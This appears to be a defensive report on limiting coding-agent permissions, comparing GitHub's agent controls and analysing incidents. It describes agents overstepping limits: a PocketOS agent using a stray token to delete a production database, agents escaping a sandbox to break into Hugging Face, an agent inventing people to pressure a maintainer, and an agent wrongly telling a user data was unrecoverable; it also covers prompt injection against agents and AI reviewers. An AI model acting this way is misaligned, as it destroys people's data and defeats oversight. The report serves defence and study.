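| Remove Markdown files, which can contain agent instructions | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three of the above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Ignore authors who aren't on a trusted list | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four of the above | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

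Keeping the token off the disk didn't disrupt any of the ordinary tasks, so every team can do it. The trusted list stopped all nine attacks because they came from people who weren't on it, but it also denies automated review to honest newcomers. The test included only five ordinary tasks, so the measured effects on normal work are rough estimates.

In the last row, removing permission to merge prevented automatic merging, but the researchers counted an attack as successful if it achieved its original goal, such as misleading the review. In four of the nine attacks, the agent still gave a misleading review. A person who relied on that review might then merge the harmful change.

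### How GitHub restricts its hosted agent

GitHub also runs a coding agent for customers, Copilot cloud agent, with mostly built-in restrictions. The table compares it with Agentic Workflows, using GitHub's documentation on the agent's risks, Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* and GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. A fork is a separate copy of a repository that an outsider can use to propose changes.

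| | Agentic Workflows | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Depends on the workflow; pull requests from forks can't by default | Users with write access to the repository |
| Where it can write | Nowhere directly; a separate job creates a branch | One branch |
| Network | List of permitted sites | Firewall, which administrators can change or turn off |
| Secrets | None in the agent's container | Only those an administrator assigns to the agent |
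| Pull request | Draft by default | Draft; the agent can't mark it ready, approve it or merge it |
| Who must approve the work | Depends on the repository's rules | A person, whose approval doesn't count if they requested the work |
| Automated tests on the pull request | Don't start by default | Wait for approval by default |

Copilot's agent never receives comments from people without write access. If a developer assigns it an outsider's issue, GitHub removes text that the website doesn't display, such as HTML comments. That removal would stop the hidden instruction in the running example, but not one in the visible part of the report. Teams should also check whose comments can start a run, because GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* mentions a new option to start the agent whenever someone comments on an issue or pull request.

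Human approval before automated tests matters because the tests run code the agent wrote, sometimes in a workflow with access to secrets. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, since it can't find out whether its fix works until the tests run. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub announced a setting that lets administrators skip this approval, and acknowledged the risk. The setting is much safer in a repository whose test workflows have no access to secrets.

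### Branches, deployment keys and backups

Both systems normally produce a pull request, so they depend on repository controls that predate coding agents. A protected branch accepts changes only under conditions that administrators set, such as passing tests and an approving review. The write job in the running example needs this protection because its token would otherwise allow a bug in the job's code to change the main branch. GitHub enforces these conditions when it receives the change, regardless of what the job has already checked.

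A common rule is that someone other than the author must approve a change. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended the principle behind this rule, separation of privilege, which they compared to a lock that needs two keys. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, no second person has agreed to it. GitHub prevents this for Copilot's agent, but a team whose agent opens pull requests from a bot account may need its own rule, since the bot counts as the author. Administrators should also limit who can dismiss a review that blocks a change. According to the newsletter Main Branch, anyone with write access could do this until GitHub added a setting to restrict it.

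Deployment keys need separate protection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share. Instead of using such a key, a deployment job can request a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the job's repository and its branch or deployment target. The cloud provider checks the statement against its own rules and returns a temporary credential. If the rules accept only the main branch of `photo-sorter`, a job on the agent's branch gets no credential. If they accept any branch, unreviewed code might be able to get one. According to GitHub, the Agentic Workflows compiler reminds developers to check these rules.

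Some services accept only stored keys. GitHub recommends exposing a powerful key only to the job that needs it and requiring a reviewer's approval before a workflow can use a very sensitive one.

Many companies test changes on a staging system before they install them on the production system that customers use. If the two are in separate cloud accounts, an agent with full control of staging can't change production. The separation fails if a staging credential also works in production, and it doesn't protect customer data copied into staging for tests.

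Some agents need permission to change production data, and could delete it by mistake. To limit the loss, a company can keep backups in an account that neither the agent nor the pipeline can access. It can also set a retention lock, which stops anyone from deleting a backup before a certain date. With daily backups, a company whose agent wiped a database would lose about a day's data at most, as long as someone noticed before the last good copy expired and the team could restore it. Backups don't help if the agent leaks the data.

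### Harmful code that passes review

In the running example, the backdoor in `src/open.py` is now in a draft pull request. If a reviewer misses it and someone merges the change, the pipeline may use its own valid credentials, which the agent never held, to publish the program. The backdoor then runs with whatever access the program has on its users' computers.

A reviewer is more likely to miss a few harmful lines in a large change. By default, Agentic Workflows allows a pull request to alter up to 100 files and contain up to 1,024 kilobytes of changes, which is about 26,000 lines at 40 characters each. That is far more than anyone could review carefully in one sitting. The example workflow lowers the file limit to 10, and a team could lower the size limit too.

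Anthropic's experiment shows a risk of relying on people, since testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as approval prompts accumulated. The experiment tested commands rather than code, and a code reviewer usually has more time and context. But a long queue of pull requests could have a similar effect on reviewers, because agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them.

GitHub is adding more automated review as agents write more code. In August 2026, it extended Copilot's code review to very large pull requests and let it automatically review pull requests that bots open (GitHub, 2026). According to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), a redesign in November combined several independent AI reviewers to find more bugs with fewer false alarms.

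However, an attacker can try to manipulate these reviewers. Isbarov and colleagues found that an instruction file in an outsider's pull request could make an AI reviewer overlook a security flaw that it reported without the file. Seven of the nine models they tested were vulnerable to attacks through such files, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the two attacks tried on each. A workflow can avoid this problem by loading instruction files only from the protected main branch.

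An AI review can now also replace a person's approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and a new change to the pull request cancels the approval. If a repository requires only one approval, Copilot can meet that requirement without a person approving the change. Administrators can restrict Copilot's approvals to certain files, so a team could let it approve documentation and still require a person to approve code.

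Automated tests can settle narrower questions, such as whether the program now opens `holiday photos.jpg` and whether particular older features still work. They can't show that the program does nothing else, because a backdoor that responds to one secret file name will pass every test that doesn't use that name. The agent may also have weakened the tests, so the team should keep some that the agent's pull requests can't change.

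Other tools look for known kinds of problems. Copilot's agent checks its own code for passwords, common security flaws and dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and tries to fix any it finds before finishing. These checks help catch ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can design a backdoor that matches none of the patterns they look for.

A team can also limit what the finished program can do. A photo sorter may need to read and move pictures, but it probably doesn't need internet access. If the operating system blocks that access, a backdoor in the program can still damage the pictures, but sending them to an outsider becomes much harder.

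## Where do these measures fail in practice?

The bug report example is invented, but researchers demonstrated nearly the same leak in May 2025. Four later incidents included two deleted databases and a break-in at another company. No outsider manipulated the agent in any of these four incidents.

### A leak through a public issue

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a test of GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to repositories. Researchers put instructions in a public issue, and an agent that read the issue leaked data from the user's private repositories. The researchers didn't need a bug in the server to do this. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could read the private data because it worked through the user's account.

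A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, whatever the model did. Six months earlier, OWASP had recommended giving models the minimum access necessary. A rule in the harness that let each session open only one repository would also have worked. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers could have avoided the problem by checking every action, but that the researchers suspected many users had chosen "always allow".

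GitHub (2025) later added a check that searches the connector's calls on public repositories for secrets such as tokens. The check could stop an agent from posting a password, but ordinary private code may contain nothing the check would recognise. The later GitLost demonstration also relied on an agent that could read private data and post publicly.

### Two deleted databases

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted data from a production database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the database belonged to a demo app, though Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025).

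Replit then used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent with permission to change test data could also change live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the databases automatically. Replit now prevents the agent from modifying the production database directly, but the agent can still affect it indirectly, because publishing an app applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent has deleted a column during development, a user who publishes without checking could lose the live data in that column.

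The second deletion, at PocketOS, did more damage. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging system when it hit a credential mismatch. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, reports that the agent found another token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions unless requested.

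PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. The tokens Abdelwahab describes for scripts limit access to a workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of operation, so a token for managing production domains might still have allowed the deletion.

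Railway delayed every deletion made in its dashboard by 48 hours so that users could undo it, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, which deleted data at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. Had the delay been there earlier, PocketOS could have reversed the agent's mistake even though the token was too broad. Railway eventually recovered all the data, but by then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy and its customers had spent a Saturday working without their recent bookings.

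### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

Two incidents in July 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests for which the testers had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during such tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

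OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the agents could contact an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. While searching for the answers to their exercises, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

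The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that nobody needed to stop them. The agents' activity disabled the package service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a login that many agents had shared, and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were online again the next day.

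In the other case, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and the agents didn't try to break out of the sandbox, which they had no need to do because they already had internet access.

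AISI is now building finer network controls. A list of permitted sites might not be enough, because agents that need tools from GitHub could still post there, as this one did. The control would also have to distinguish downloading from posting. According to the news site DIGIT, the NCSC's August advice suggests this kind of control, using a proxy that identifies what the traffic is for and prompts a person before the agent communicates outside agreed limits.

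### Manipulation and error

| Case | What set it off | Permission behind the damage | Missing or faulty check | What the guidance would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub connector | An outsider's text, in a demonstration | Access to all the user's repositories | No limit on combining repositories in a session | A token for one repository would have prevented the leak |
| Replit | The agent's error | Write access to a shared database | No separation of test and live data | Separate databases would have protected the live data |
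| PocketOS | The agent's error | Account-wide token in a local file | Immediate deletion through the API | Keeping the token out of reach, or requiring approval, would have prevented the deletion |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents' search for answers | Access to a service that could reach the internet | Flaws in the service and no sufficient second barrier | More isolation and an early halt might have prevented the break-in |
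| AISI | The agents' pursuit of their task | Open internet access | No limit on sites or on posting | Blocking connections by default would probably have prevented most of the actions |

Only the GitHub case involved manipulation by outsiders, and they were researchers. This fits OWASP's finding that injection is uncommon in incident records, though five well-known cases can't show how common it is.

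In the Hugging Face case, manipulation and error are also hard to tell apart. The agents left messages for one another on the package service, and OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent paused after recognising that attacking a real company was probably outside its task, but another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A harness that treats only outsiders' text as untrusted would miss such a message, so it should treat text from other agents as untrusted too.

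### What still goes wrong under good practice

Some harm comes from actions the agent must be allowed to take, such as proposing code. Limiting an agent to predefined tools rules out actions for which no tool exists, but if one of the tools deletes databases, the agent can still delete the wrong one. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's MCP server because the server offers only predefined tools is therefore too strong.

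Broad permissions also persist because they are easier to set up. Crane didn't know that the domain token could delete a database, and wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known. In May 2026 guidance reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC told organisations never to give agents unrestricted access to critical systems. A team that doesn't test what each token allows can break that rule while believing it has followed it, as PocketOS might have.

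Permissions can become riskier even when nobody changes them. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models. Later models could do much more with that access, and AISI says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The surrounding systems change too, and OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a security gap. A team that reviews an agent's access only at launch would miss both problems, so it should repeat the review whenever it changes the model or the systems the agent can reach.

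Enforcement can fail because of a bug, as in OpenAI's package service, or because a rule doesn't cover every route, as at Railway. The gap at Railway was visible 11 days before PocketOS lost its database, when another customer lost data through the same API operation. *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, describes that loss. A Railway employee replied that the company's documentation described the deletion as permanent. It isn't known whether an agent made the request, but the lack of a delay before deletion was dangerous for people and scripts as well.

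Human review can fail even when reviewers are careful. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June alert and still misjudged it. Reviewers therefore need enough knowledge to recognise a serious warning, and a rule for when to stop the agent if the evidence is unclear. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Reviewers may also become targets, as the open-source maintainer did. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

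### Why more capable models strain the approach

A deterministic check offers a guarantee only if the agent can't exploit a flaw in the code that enforces it. In its August 2026 advice, the NCSC warned that agents may find weaknesses in their technical controls and escape a sandbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Test results from December make this warning more pressing. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network took five months to build. The fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes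 and cost about $50. NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Some of the test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The models also had instructions to break in, so the results don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would try. But they show that a competent design can contain flaws its builders don't know about and that a model can find them cheaply. The same is probably true of the logins, access rules and internal services that restrict an agent.

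The blast radius of a more capable agent is harder to estimate, because an agent that finds a flaw can take actions its permissions were meant to prevent. In OpenAI's tests, agents shared credentials and discoveries, so together they could do more damage than one would estimate for any single agent.

Blocked tasks can also prompt an agent to look for another route, and tight permissions can themselves block a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), yet these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages. Some of AISI's tasks were misconfigured, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it couldn't solve them within the rules. The PocketOS agent looked for a token after a credential failed. Yang and colleagues found that models were quicker to use more powerful tools after other tools failed. A harness should therefore give the agent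 an acceptable way to stop and report that it needs more access, and should alert someone after repeated refusals.

Removing access is safer than guarding it because there is less enforcement code to get wrong. For example, a credential can't leak from a machine it was never put on. According to DIGIT, the NCSC's advice sets out four levels of network restriction, and the strictest combines a locally hosted model with no external network access. The advice's strictest option for computing is dedicated hardware. Few software teams could work this way, because the leading models run on their suppliers' servers and many projects need to download components.

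OpenAI recommends several independent controls where some access has to remain, and concludes that least privilege is "as vital as ever". It now places two layers of network isolation around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding group of machines. The second layer helps only if it doesn't share a weakness with the first. OpenAI already had outbound network controls before the incident, and they stopped one agent's direct attempt to get online. That agent then went through the package service, which the controls allowed to connect.

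Faster agents leave people less time to respond. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents went from one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. An alert within that time might have interrupted the break-in, but it would have come far too late for PocketOS, where only a block on the deletion or a way to undo it would have helped.

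Better models also help defenders, because they resist more injections than older ones and OpenAI is using its own models to search its systems for flaws. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the harness and instructions from its commercial coding agent cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. But this improvement comes largely from influencing the model's behaviour, and PocketOS's written instructions didn't prevent the deletion.

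### How much harm do the measures prevent?

Incident records are a poor guide to where these measures fail, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about losses and some incidents go unnoticed. AISI is auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. The earlier data loss at Railway appeared in a support thread, while the PocketOS incident became widely known because the company's founder wrote about it. Even the PocketOS entry in the AI Incident Database, *Railway API*, is based on only three reports.

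Damage that a measure prevents usually leaves no public record. One exception is *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, posted by a Railway customer, danniel-porto, who believed that Railway's own agent had erased a database. Automated support replied that the deletion had only been proposed and that the screenshots showed it as discarded. If the reply was right, the staging step worked, and the case became public only because the customer thought the deletion had gone through.

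A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a company runs an agent 1,000 times without an incident, and the runs are independent and equally risky, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per run at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 300 incidents. This assumes the company would have noticed any incident in the first 1,000 runs.

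Benchmarks count failures more reliably, but they leave out much of what went wrong in these cases. They usually give an agent a fixed set of tools, whereas PocketOS lost its database through a token that nobody had meant the agent to use. Harmful behaviour was probably more common in the July tests than it is in ordinary work, because those tests used reduced safeguards and very hard tasks.

The organisations' own accounts are the best source for the technical details, but each organisation has an interest in how readers assign blame. OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident, and the monitoring may not do as well against new behaviour. Early accounts can also be wrong. Crane wrote that PocketOS had lost three months of data, but Railway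 later recovered it.

A narrower token would have prevented the GitHub leak, separate databases would have protected Replit's user, and a delay on deletions would have let PocketOS recover quickly, all without relying on the model to behave well. The evidence is weaker that restrictions can contain agents that actively search for flaws, since OpenAI's controls blocked some routes and missed others.

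None of this evidence shows what share of harm the measures prevent overall. To estimate it, companies would have to report how many tasks their agents ran, which requests the checks refused, and how many of those requests would have caused damage. The last number is the hardest to obtain because many refused requests are harmless, and someone would have to work out what the rest would have done.
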